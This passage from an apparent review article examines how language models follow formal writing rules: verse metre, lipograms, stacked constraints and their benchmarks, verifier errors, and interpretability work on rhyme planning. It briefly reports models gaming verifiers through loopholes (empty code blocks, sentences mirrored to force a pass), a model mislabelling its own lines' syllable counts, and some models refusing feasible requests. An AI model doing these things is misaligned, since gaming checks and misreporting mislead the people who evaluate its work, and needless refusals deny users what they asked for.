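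Poems failed more often than errors in single lines can explain. In the four-line poems with five characters to a line, 96.25 per cent of lines were correct. If errors were independent, 86 per cent of those poems would have four correct lines (0.9625⁴), but only 65 per cent passed. Much of the gap must come from the rules on how the tones of neighbouring lines match or contrast, which checking one line at a time would miss.

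General models do worse on this verse, and other models may not detect the errors. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, had six small open models write 15,000 poems in the Tang style, with prompts that named a form and a poet to imitate. The six models then scored one another's poems, and scholars of classical Chinese poetry scored 150 poems by the three models that ranked highest. For prosody (tones, rhyme and rhythm), the scholars gave Qwen2.5-7B an average of 4.46 out of 5 and Gemma-2-9B 1.72. Gemma's poems often broke the rules and sometimes included English words.

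The models had rated Gemma almost level with Qwen. Across Gemma's 50 poems, the models' prosody scores did not correlate significantly with the scholars' (−0.18), though their theme scores correlated fairly well (0.62). Ma and colleagues had only one scholar rate each poem and used no verifier, so their scores cannot be converted into a pass rate. But a gap of nearly three points on a five-point scale is hard to explain by one reader's taste.

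*Shaer* reports pass rates for Arabic verse, as judged by a neural classifier. The system is Yehia-7B, an Arabic language model, trained further on about 109,000 classical poems. On 3,481 test prompts, the original model produced the requested metre in 26.5 per cent of poems and the further-trained model in 95.2 per cent.

The trained model had more trouble with length. It produced the exact number of half-lines requested in 98.4 per cent of poems of one to three verses, but in only 29.0 per cent of poems of 11 to 20 verses, while its accuracy on metre stayed between 93 and 97 per cent at every length. In English, models tend to get the number of lines right and the metre wrong. The reverse result in Arabic suggests that neither rule is harder in itself, and that much depends on a model's training.

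Three language models also judged the Arabic poems for quality. On average, they rated the original Yehia-7B above the trained version for meaning, fluency and coherence, although the original missed the metre nearly three-quarters of the time.

### What has changed since 2024

The first large measurements of this gap used models that are now obsolete. For *Zero-Shot Metrical Poetry Generation with Open Language Models* (2024), Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira collected 2,600 poems from two sizes of Llama 2, using plain prompts such as a request for four eight-syllable lines about nature. The larger model wrote the requested number of lines in 90 per cent of cases when asked for four, but in only 33 per cent when asked for 14.

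The model did much worse on syllables. When the prompt asked for eight syllables per line, only 26 per cent of lines had eight. The success rate was 17 per cent for ten syllables and under 1 per cent for thirteen. The checker, Erato, makes many mistakes, but not enough to explain figures this low. In one exchange, the model often wrote "(7 syllables)" at the end of a line regardless of the line's actual length. About three quarters of the lines rhymed, although the prompts never mentioned rhyme.

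In the same year, Walsh, Preus and Gronski's *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* examined 5,760 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and styles. Apart from a few outliers, GPT-4's sonnets had exactly 14 lines. It kept to the standard lengths more closely than the human poets in the comparison, some of whom departed from them on purpose. Bino A. Realuyo, for example, ends a 15-line poem with the words "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet".

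The exception was limericks, which normally have five lines. The median length was 25 lines for both models, usually because the model wrote several limericks in a row. One request for a limerick produced five four-line stanzas of mostly iambic verse, rhyming AABB. Walsh and colleagues call rhymed iambic quatrains the models' default. Four-line stanzas made up 60 per cent of GPT-4's stanzas and 17 per cent of the human poets'.

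By 2025 models had improved at the most familiar syllable pattern. Glaser reports that a prompt could consistently get a 5-7-5 haiku in English, but not a 6-8-6 poem. Counting syllables is no harder in 6-8-6, so the difference suggests that models had learned a common pattern rather than a general ability to count syllables. For English metre, the best recent figure is the 50 per cent in *POEMetric*. It can't be compared with the Llama 2 results to measure progress, because the two tests set different tasks and used different checkers.

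As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure how well any model released in the second half of the year writes in metre. Studies have used recent models in other roles. GPT-5.6 Terra was one of the judges for *Shaer*, and Tiryaki had Claude Opus 5.5 scan Ottoman verse rather than write it. *POEMetric* came out in April 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better than its scores suggest. GPT-5 scored 99 per cent on COLLIE's counting and position rules, which shows how quickly such scores can rise.

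### Writing without a letter

A banned letter is the easiest rule to check. In the best-known recent experiment, *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) rewrote all of *The Great Gatsby*, about 47,000 words, without the letter "e", which appears in more than a third of the novel's words. They used a program that blocked every token containing an "e", so the final text has no violations, but the experiment doesn't show how often models would follow the rule on their own.

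The experiment does measure how much avoiding the letter "e" damages the text. The opening of the novel, "In my younger and more vulnerable years", became "In my youth and my most fragility" in Llama 2's version. Llama 3 wrote better English but changed the meaning. Fitzgerald's narrator remembers one piece of advice from his father, while Llama 3's narrator describes a father who was always wise. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where the original scores 1, Llama 3's text scored 0.71 and the novel with every "e" deleted scored 0.61.

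Llama 3's version had slightly fewer grammatical errors than Fitzgerald's text (1.08 versus 1.19), while Llama 2's had 16.4. The comparison with Fitzgerald unfairly favors the model because Balasubramanian and colleagues had already corrected the rewritten text with the same grammar checker they used to measure it.

In early attempts, models told simply to rewrite a passage without the letter "e" often deleted each "e" and left the rest of the word, as in "youngr". A verifier for the letter rule would pass that text, but readers would reject it. This is the opposite of the failure in metrical verse, where fluent text breaks the rule. Avoiding "e" is hard for people too. Ernest Vincent Wright tied down the "e" key of his typewriter to write his novel *Gadsby* (1939), but a few uses of the letter still got through.

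### Which rules models keep

The table groups the evidence by type of rule. All of it comes from models that predate the current ones, and most of it comes from prompts that asked for several things at once.

| Rule | Usually kept | Often broken |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | Well-known forms, such as GPT-4's sonnets (Walsh and colleagues) | Limericks by GPT-4; longer poems by *Shaer* |
| Number of syllables | 5-7-5 in English (Glaser) | Unusual patterns such as 6-8-6 |
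| Stress or tone pattern | Single lines of Chinese verse (*Jiuge-Tuiqiao*); Arabic metre after special training | English metre and rhyme together (Li and colleagues); tones across a whole Chinese poem |
| Rhyme | Rhyme of some kind in English; the set rhymes of Chinese verse in a specialised system | A specified scheme that differs from the default; unrhymed verse |
| Banned letter | Always, if a program blocks the letter (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | No rate for models working unaided |

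In this table, the familiarity of a form affects compliance more than the kind of rule does. Models keep to the 14 lines of a sonnet and the 5-7-5 syllables of a haiku, which are common in their training data, but fail when a prompt changes the number. Compliance also depends on the language. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of attempts at rhyming verse in Modern Greek were valid when models worked without a rule-based checker.

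Whether a tendency to rhyme helps a model follow a rule depends on the rule's wording. About 90 per cent of GPT-4's poems in 2024 contained at least one rhyme, against 65 per cent of the human poems. This tendency helps when a prompt asks for couplets, but it makes a model more likely to break a rule for ABCB, which forbids a rhyme between the first and third lines, or for blank verse, which forbids a rhyme scheme altogether.

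### Why readers' approval is not evidence of compliance

People often like generated verse. *Phun-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which readers rated GPT-3.5's poems above human poems for qualities such as rhythm. Glaser points out that the prompt was only a request for a short poem in the style of a named poet, so the poems had no set metre, rhyme scheme or length to follow. Glaser thinks the readers were responding to rhymed quatrains, which they recognised as what poetry sounds like. If so, readers may partly enjoy the same default to quatrains that makes a model fail a request for a limerick.

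In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, 144 students at Japanese universities read haiku by six models mixed with haiku by people. They did no better than chance at identifying haiku by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. Their ratings for qualities such as fluency correlated with who they believed had written the poem rather than who actually had. But the students never saw a haiku that broke the rules, because the researchers had first removed every generated poem that lacked a season word or the 5-7-5 pattern. The share removed varied a great deal from model to model, and the survey results don't reflect those failures.

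The poems that experts prefer tend to be more metrically correct. Koziev had experts choose between two Russian poems written to the same prompt. In the first round of 3,080 pairs, which included work by some weak models, the preferred poems averaged 0.66 on his scale of metrical correctness and the others 0.39. In a second round of 795 pairs, with two models of similar quality and some human poems, the averages were 0.58 and 0.51.

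He then used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the experts' choices agreed with a rule of always picking the more metrical poem. Kappa was 0.38 in the first round and 0.18 in the second. If each side of a pair wins about equally often, the rule would match the experts in about 69 per cent of pairs in the first round and 59 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. These figures overstate how much a casual reader's preference reveals about metre, since Koziev had asked his experts to consider versification.

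Even if a reader's opinion of a poem were more closely connected to its compliance, it would be no substitute for a check, because compliance depends on the prompt as well as the poem. A ballad that rhymes ABAB complies with a prompt for ABAB and fails a prompt for ABCB, though a reader would enjoy it equally in both cases.

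## What happens when many constraints must hold at once?

As a prompt adds rules, models follow each one less often, and their chance of following all of them falls much faster. Vasileva measured both effects in August 2026 with Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the benchmark that includes the essay on renewable energy without the letter "e". Each probe has one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types, and programs made all 369,753 checks on the output of 15 models. In probes with eight rules, the models followed about 41 per cent of the individual rules but followed all eight only 5.7 per cent of the time.

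A program builds each probe by drawing rules at random, filling in details such as the banned letter or the word count, shuffling the rules and adding a topic. The rules range from simple prohibitions, such as no digits, to requirements on the whole text, such as an exact number of characters. The program rejects combinations known to conflict, for example 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. It rejects about 32 per cent of draws with four rules and 98 per cent of those with twelve.

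The difficulty was partly a choice. In a pilot on three models, Vasileva adjusted the rules, aiming for models to pass each one 20 to 80 per cent of the time on its own. With easier rules, the collapse would come only when more of them were combined.

### Two pass rates

Take *m* probes with *k* rules each, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to probe *i* meets its rule *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The two pass rates are then

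per-constraint pass rate = (1/*mk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

strict pass rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the response meets every rule in the probe.

The per-constraint rate does not determine the strict rate, which counts only responses that follow every rule. If every response to an eight-rule probe breaks exactly one rule, the per-constraint rate is 87.5 per cent and the strict rate is zero. If seven in eight responses follow every rule and the rest break all eight, both rates are 87.5 per cent.

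If a model has the same chance *p* of keeping each of *k* rules, and failures are independent, its chance of keeping them all (the strict rate) is *p*ᵏ. To keep all eight rules half the time, it needs a *p* of 0.917. To keep all eight nine times in ten, it needs 0.987.

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint rate follows a simple curve:

rate(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule therefore lowers the rate by about 8 per cent of its current value. Vasileva fitted the curve to probes with one to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. (An earlier version of the study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had the rate levelling off at about 16 per cent. In the August data, a curve with such a floor fits no better, and the fitted floor is zero.)

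Results differ widely between models, which the average does not show. The table gives the per-constraint rates for eight models, in per cent, and the last column gives the strict rate over all probes.

| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Strict, all probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 64.2 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 49.6 |
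| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3 | 73.3 | 50.2 | 23.5 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1 | 64.6 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 12.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 7.2 |

GPT-5.5's strict rate fell below 50 per cent at seven rules, while 12 of the 15 models fell below that level at three rules or fewer. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules, but that limit is too high for most of these models.

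Claude 4.7 Opus followed a larger share of the rules in four-rule probes than in one-rule probes. Extra rules can hardly make each one easier to follow, so short and long probes must differ in more than the number of rules. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) objects to mixed sets of rules in general because the number of rules varies together with their kind and difficulty. The conflict filter adds to the problem here because the few twelve-rule combinations that pass it are not a random sample of the rules.

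### Do the failures happen independently?

Vasileva argues that the collapse needs no interference between rules, because multiplying many pass rates below 1 gives a small number. The evidence is the low correlation between rules, measured by φ, which is 0 when one rule's result gives no information about the other's and 1 when the two rules always pass or fail together. Ignoring its sign, φ averages 0.067 for pairs of rules from different groups and 0.087 for pairs from the same group. A few pairs are much more strongly correlated because both rules depend on the same feature of the text. For example, φ is 0.50 for an acrostic and an exact sentence count, since a response with too few sentences breaks both.

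If the eight rules were independent and each was met 41 per cent of the time, the strict rate, or the share of responses that meet all eight, would be 0.08 per cent (0.41⁸). The observed rate is about 70 times that. Part of the excess comes from averaging over models of unequal ability, because a few strong models produce most of the full passes. Raising each model's own per-rule pass rate on eight-rule prompts to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5 per cent, three-quarters of it from GPT-5.5. The calculation can also let a model's pass rate vary between responses, just enough to produce a correlation of 0.067 between any two rules.

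| Assumption for eight-rule probes | Expected strict rate |
|---|---|
| All models alike, failures independent | 0.08% |
| Each model at its own rate, failures independent | 1.5% |
| Each model at its own rate, correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Differences in difficulty between rules don't explain the gap on their own. Suppose a model always keeps two of four rules and never keeps the other two, for an average of 50 per cent. Only one of the six possible pairs consists of the two easy rules, so the strict rate for two-rule probes is 17 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected if the model kept each rule half the time, independently. Unequal difficulty lowers the strict rate whenever a program draws different rules at random from a pool. It can raise the rate only if easy rules appear together more often than they would by chance. The conflict filter may cause some of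 this grouping, but how much is unknown.

The last estimate in the table differs from the observed rate by 3.0 points, and most of this remaining gap probably comes from responses that fail nearly every rule at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags in only 46.9 per cent of its responses, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 72.9 per cent. When the tags were missing, the programs checked the whole output, including the model's working, and many rules failed together. A model's strict rate can't exceed its per-constraint rate, and would equal it if every response passed or failed all its rules. In that case, these two models would have strict rates of 30.2 and 12.1 per cent at eight rules, which would add 2.8 points to the average over 15 models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro could add up to 3.2 more, because they often refused a probe, and a refusal breaks most of its rules.

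GPT-5.5's failures also cluster somewhat. With six rules, it followed 85.8 per cent of the individual rules, which would give a strict rate of 40 per cent if failures were independent. Its actual strict rate was at least 50 per cent.

Vasileva also reports that models pass more often than independence would predict, by 26 points with one rule and by about one point with twelve. The 26-point gap can't describe how rules combine, because with only one rule the actual and predicted pass rates are the same by definition. The prediction apparently uses each rule's average pass rate over probes of all sizes, which is too low for short probes, so these figures are poor evidence for or against independence.

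An earlier experiment separates two effects that the word "collapse" covers, the fall in each rule's own pass rate and the added chances to fail when there are more rules. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave older models up to ten compatible rules at once and tried to predict the strict rate by multiplying the pass rates of the individual rules. With rates measured for each rule alone, the prediction for ten rules was off by 34 percentage points on average. With rates measured alongside nine other rules, it was off by 2. Treating failures as independent worked well in their data, but only after they had allowed for the fall in each rule's own rate.

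A model's compliance with one rule can fall steeply when others are added. In a set of programming tasks, Harada and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a limit on line length 97 per cent of the time when it was the only rule and 2 per cent of the time when there were five others. Independent failures can't explain this drop, because they would leave the pass rate for any single rule unchanged. In Vasileva's data, if the models had kept their one-rule pass rates in eight-rule probes and failures had been independent, the strict rate would have been 15 per cent.

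Some rules interfere with each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested every pair in a pool of 22 rules. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy. About 12 per cent of the rest failed significantly more often than the rules' individual results would predict, although the paper's confidence interval, 4.6 to 11.6 per cent, just excludes that figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, never produced both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions". The most disruptive rule required the response to be valid JSON, a strict data format. In one eight-rule example, obeying it made GPT-5-mini break four other rules, including one against capital letters.

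Failures can also cluster because a model loses its place in a long answer. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) asked models to copy lists of unrelated words while replacing certain words according to rules. A model that skips a passage may make the later replacements correctly but in the wrong positions, so one slip can look like hundreds of broken rules. Kutomanov also found that the spread of difficulty between requests changes with the load, so using a single correlation for all numbers of rules, as the table above does, is only a rough approximation.

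In an image-based version of Vasileva's test, ten models had to select objects from a generated scene according to several rules. Their failures were strongly correlated, with φ averaging 0.89. A model that misperceived the scene failed most of the rules about it.

### Partial compliance and the kinds of rule

The difference between Vasileva's partial scores and pass rates is largest for rules that apply to every word. When responses could not repeat any word, the average score was 78.6 per cent, but only 28.4 per cent of responses passed. For rules that a model can satisfy in one place, such as including certain words, the difference was about 2 points.

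Vasileva interprets the score as measuring whether a model understands a rule, and the pass rate as measuring whether it can follow it. Lipograms make that reading doubtful, because most letters in any English text are not the banned one, so a model that ignored the rule completely would probably still score well. In the impossible probes described below, lipograms scored 98.4 per cent on average, although only 32.9 per cent passed.

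The lipogram figures do show how often models comply when working without a filter. The 15 models kept the letter rule 47 per cent of the time when it was the only rule and 45 per cent when there were eight or more. Among responses that tried and failed, about 71 per cent of the violations came in the first fifth of the text. Vasileva takes this as a sign that models use the banned letter right away instead of gradually forgetting the ban. But a model that ignored the ban would also usually break it early.

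As Vasileva added more rules, compliance fell about twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about particular letters and words. This ranking is less certain than the overall collapse in compliance. In the earlier version, which had 30 rules and 14 models, compliance fell fastest for rules about relations between items, and the rate of decline was unrelated to how hard a rule was by itself. In the August data, difficulty and decline are clearly correlated.

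### Planning, correction and repeated attempts

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was to have the model plan before writing. Planning made almost no difference compared with a control that had the same token budget, and both fitted curves give a per-constraint rate of 64 per cent at eight rules. The larger token budget alone helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose strict rate then fell below 50 per cent at five rules instead of three.

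The second remedy was to return the model's answer to it with a request to check and revise it. This raised the strict rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third gave a model five attempts and counted the probe as passed if any one of them kept every rule. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is now the chance that a single attempt passes in full. The gain would be largest when *p* is about 0.33, where five attempts would raise the strict rate by 53 points to 87 per cent. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, although the five texts were almost always different. A model that fails a probe once is evidently likely to fail it again. This remedy also requires a verifier to pick out the successful attempt.

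Rewriting the prompt helps some models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort a list of rules by type, merge those that overlapped and state which should take priority in a conflict. With the rewritten prompts, the share of rules that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points on lists of eight to twenty rules, but Sonnet's own share did not rise.

### Refusals and impossible requests

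GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable probes that they failed, GPT-5.5 refused 17 per cent, and the Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused under 1 per cent. A low score can therefore reflect refusals as well as failed attempts. GPT-5.5 failed the lipogram rule 58 times, but 50 of those failures were refusals that used the banned letter in claiming that the request was infeasible. The other eight were failed attempts. Llama 3.1 405B failed 511 times and never refused.

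Some of the refusals may have been right. The benchmark's design includes 57 probes that no text can satisfy, but the analysis classes 444 as impossible, so the conflict filter apparently missed the other 387. Some of the remaining 4,083 probes may also be impossible, because passing the filter doesn't prove that a solution exists. COLLIE avoids this uncertainty by taking its target values from real texts.

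No model passed any of the 444 impossible probes. Vasileva concludes that the verifiers are "airtight", but this result shows only that they didn't accept these bad responses. It doesn't measure how often they reject good ones.

The impossible probes also show which rules models break when they can't follow them all. When a prompt banned a letter and required words that contained it, models included the required words in 73 to 100 per cent of cases and obeyed the ban in 0 to 7 per cent. When a prompt both required and banned digits, models usually left them out. In longer impossible probes, models mostly missed exact word or character counts and obeyed simple prohibitions.

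A few results did not follow this order. One prompt banned "r" and required a ranking of animals whose names all contain it, such as rabbit and raven. Models got the ranking right in 33 per cent of cases and kept the letter rule in 7 per cent, though they usually keep that rule better in long prompts. Vasileva suggests that a model keeps the rule that took more planning, but the result comes from only three probes.

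### Verifier errors, loopholes and token limits

Vasileva audited the 30 verifiers of the earlier version and found that they had wrongly reported a failure in 5,733 of 82,628 checks. Correcting these errors would raise the per-constraint pass rate by about seven percentage points.

Nearly two-thirds of the verifier's errors came from remarks models added to their answers, such as "I avoided the letter 'j'" after an essay with no "j" in it. These remarks accounted for 78 per cent of GPT-5.4 Pro's apparent lipogram failures. The verifier also sometimes treated the asterisks around a bold letter as the first character of a sentence. It rejected correct solutions to logic puzzles because 106 of the 189 had more than one answer and it accepted only one.

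Answer tags removed most of these errors. In the August data, notes and similar remarks account for only 210 of the 5,267 lipogram failures. A second audit, of the 36-rule version, then found four new problems. In one, when a model quoted the instructions, the program sometimes took the quoted tag for the start of the answer, which affected at least 7,581 checks. Vasileva fixed three of the four and rescored the responses before the final analysis, so the headline figures include those corrections. The remaining problem is that the program that reads ranked lists still fails on some formats, and about 27 per cent of the sampled failures on that rule were correct answers.

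The second audit sampled only failures that came close to passing, so it gives no overall error rate. Even a small error rate for each rule would noticeably lower the strict rate, as with sonnets checked line by line.

Using a language model as the judge can produce much larger errors. In tests by Harada and colleagues, 21.3 per cent of responses kept all ten rules when scored by rule-based checks, compared with 65.7 per cent when GPT-4o was the judge.

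Models also passed some rules through loopholes. One rule required a certain number of code blocks, and in 82.4 per cent of passes the models printed empty ones. The verifier's published description says the blocks must not be empty, but the program evidently didn't enforce this. Another rule asked for sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted seven sentences, counted, revised, and failed with counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Llama 3.1 405B repeated its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guarantees a pass. It did this in 83 per cent of its passes on the rule. According to Vasileva, no single rule drives the collapse, so these loopholes affect the comparison of models more than the main result.

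Token limits affect the ranking even more. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning, but Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384. It ranked second with that limit and tenth with the smaller one. Other models that reason at length before answering might also have ranked higher with a larger limit.

### Is there a general limit on the number of rules?

Other tests show the same gap between partial and full compliance. In programming tasks, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that most advanced models followed every instruction less than half the time when given three or more. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Eliav in which five models produced almost no fully compliant responses once the list reached 80 rules, however it was formatted.

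Anand and Chattaraj report that models followed about 96 per cent of rules when given one at a time, but between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model, when given twenty at once. Part of that fall was unavoidable because the researchers didn't remove contradictory combinations. Their pool of 22 rules includes both a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150, and 82 per cent of all possible sets of twenty contain both.

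Models can follow far more rules when the rules are all of one simple kind. In Kutomanov's word-replacement task, GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95 per cent of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The difficulty therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as on how many there are.

The tests with the most constraints require a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list, with each word counting as one rule. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* found that the best model included 68 per cent of 500 required words. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Newer models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 generally included 99 per cent of the words on lists of up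 to 5,000.

The same GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in most of Vasileva's seven-rule probes, so no single number describes how many rules a model can follow. The two tests also count success differently. A report that contains 99 per cent of 5,000 required words is missing 50, and would fail a test that allows no omissions.

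## Why do models break rules they can state?

A model can discuss a rule at length in its reasoning and then break it. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3 models on the IFEval prompts with reasoning on and off, and used a search-ranking program to score how closely the reasoning dealt with each rule. For rules on counting and structure, the average score was highest in the 39 cases where the model kept the rule without reasoning but broke it with reasoning, so the models had evidently noticed the rules they broke.

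There are four main explanations. Tokens may hide the letters and sounds a rule concerns. A model that writes from left to right may not plan how a line will end. Exact counts need a running tally, which the model may keep only roughly. Training may also reward text that merely looks right. Several of these causes can act at once, but they call for different remedies.

### Tokens, letters and sounds

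"Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal, but a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may cut it into "mus" and "ical". Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, measure this mismatch at the *n* gaps between a word's letters. Let *b*ᵢ be 1 if the tokenizer cuts at gap *i* and *c*ᵢ be 1 if a syllable ends there, and let both be 0 otherwise:

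distance = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

"Musical" has six gaps, and the two divisions disagree at three of them (after "mu", "mus" and "musi"), so the distance is 0.5.

Seeing every letter would not be enough to identify a rhyme either, because a model trained only on text has to infer pronunciation from spelling, which is unreliable in English: "night" rhymes with "kite" despite their different endings. *PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) found a gap between models and people of 17 per cent for producing rhymes and 45 per cent for counting syllables.

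If tokens cause the failures, separating the letters should help. Liao and Shi trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether two words rhyme. They used only rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The classifier reached 79.8 per cent at best for Llama 3.1 8B, and 85.1 per cent when slashes separated the letters, as in "b/o/y". It reached 81.0 per cent for ByT5, which reads bytes instead of tokens, and 72.4 per cent for GPT-Neo, a token-based model nearly five times the size of ByT5.

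But when Liao and Shi asked models directly whether words rhymed, the slashes did not reliably improve the answers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given text as single characters rebuild the whole words internally and work from those, which may explain the result.

Models should also do worse on words whose tokens cross syllable boundaries. In Llama 3.1 8B, a statistical model predicted syllable counts from internal activity with a fit of 0.94 (1 is perfect) when tokens and syllables coincided, and 0.79 when they clearly did not. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a word's tokens are its syllables, the number of tokens gives the syllable count. In BERT, an older model, the fit for such words was 0.999 at the input layer, before the model had processed them.

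The case for missing information is weaker still for letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens:

count(*e*, text) = Σᵢ count(*e*, tokenᵢ)

A model has a finite vocabulary, so it could store the spelling of every token and add up the letter counts. In "A frog jumps into the pool", the only "e" comes from "the". Syllables are harder to count this way, because "-ed" is a syllable in "wanted" but not in "jumped". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that small models could count the r's in "strawberry" once their training included the spelling of each token.

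Larger models can often recover the spelling themselves. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, asked models to turn a text into a log of single keystrokes, and to rebuild a text from such a log. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning first, got 86 per cent of the logs right but rebuilt none of the texts. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, rebuilt 94 per cent. Reasoning models manage such tasks by spelling tokens out in their working, and R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer, compared with 21 for V3. The benefit depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed to do. When restoring text that contained lookalike characters, o4-mini succeeded 47 per cent of the time at high reasoning effort and 20 per cent at low effort.

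Further results count against tokens as the main cause of broken letter rules. In a set of letter puzzles with 2,007 different answers, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that word length explained failure better than token count. In Vasileva's benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B broke the lipogram rule far more often than GPT-5.5, although both models read tokens. Hou and colleagues add that models without tokens also struggle with character-level tasks.

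### Writing towards a rhyme

A model writes one token at a time and cannot change a line it has already written. It might choose a rhyme only when the line is nearly over, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it. If it chooses late, there may be no rhyming word that makes sense.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for evidence of the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing its features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

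The researchers then altered those features. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time, even where it didn't rhyme. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

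In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To redirect a rhyme, they calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

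Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in the middle of a line lead up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the researchers conclude that even the smallest models plan.

Other studies of open models found much less planning:

- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, swapped internal activity between couplets with different rhymes. In Gemma 3 27B, a swap at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B it had almost no effect, and only a swap at the first line's rhyme word worked.
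- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen3 models start the second line with little preparation. Near its end they look back to the first line for the sound. Redirecting the rhyme changed the words before it, but the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the old ones did.
- *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" with no sign of a plan.

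The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. Changing the activity on a rhyme word shows that the model uses that word, which it must do to rhyme at all. The deletion test is better evidence, but it can't distinguish a plan for the whole line from a plan for its last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short plans in larger Qwen3 models, for phrases like "in the night". Plans this short would explain why the last word can be recovered even though the line as a whole was improvised.

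If models break rules because they plan poorly, they should break rules about endings more often than rules about beginnings, and drafting should help. GPT-4's results on COLLIE fit the first prediction: it always managed a required first word but often missed a required last one. The second prediction has less support. In Vasileva's test, planning before writing helped no more than the same number of extra tokens. Maar and colleagues found that models with more signs of planning rhyme better, but larger models tend to do better on both measures, so planning may not be the reason.

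### Keeping count

To stay within a limit of 50 words or ten syllables, a model has to keep a count and update it with every word. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps such a count for characters. They gave the model prose with line breaks at a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters, without stating the width. By the third line, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

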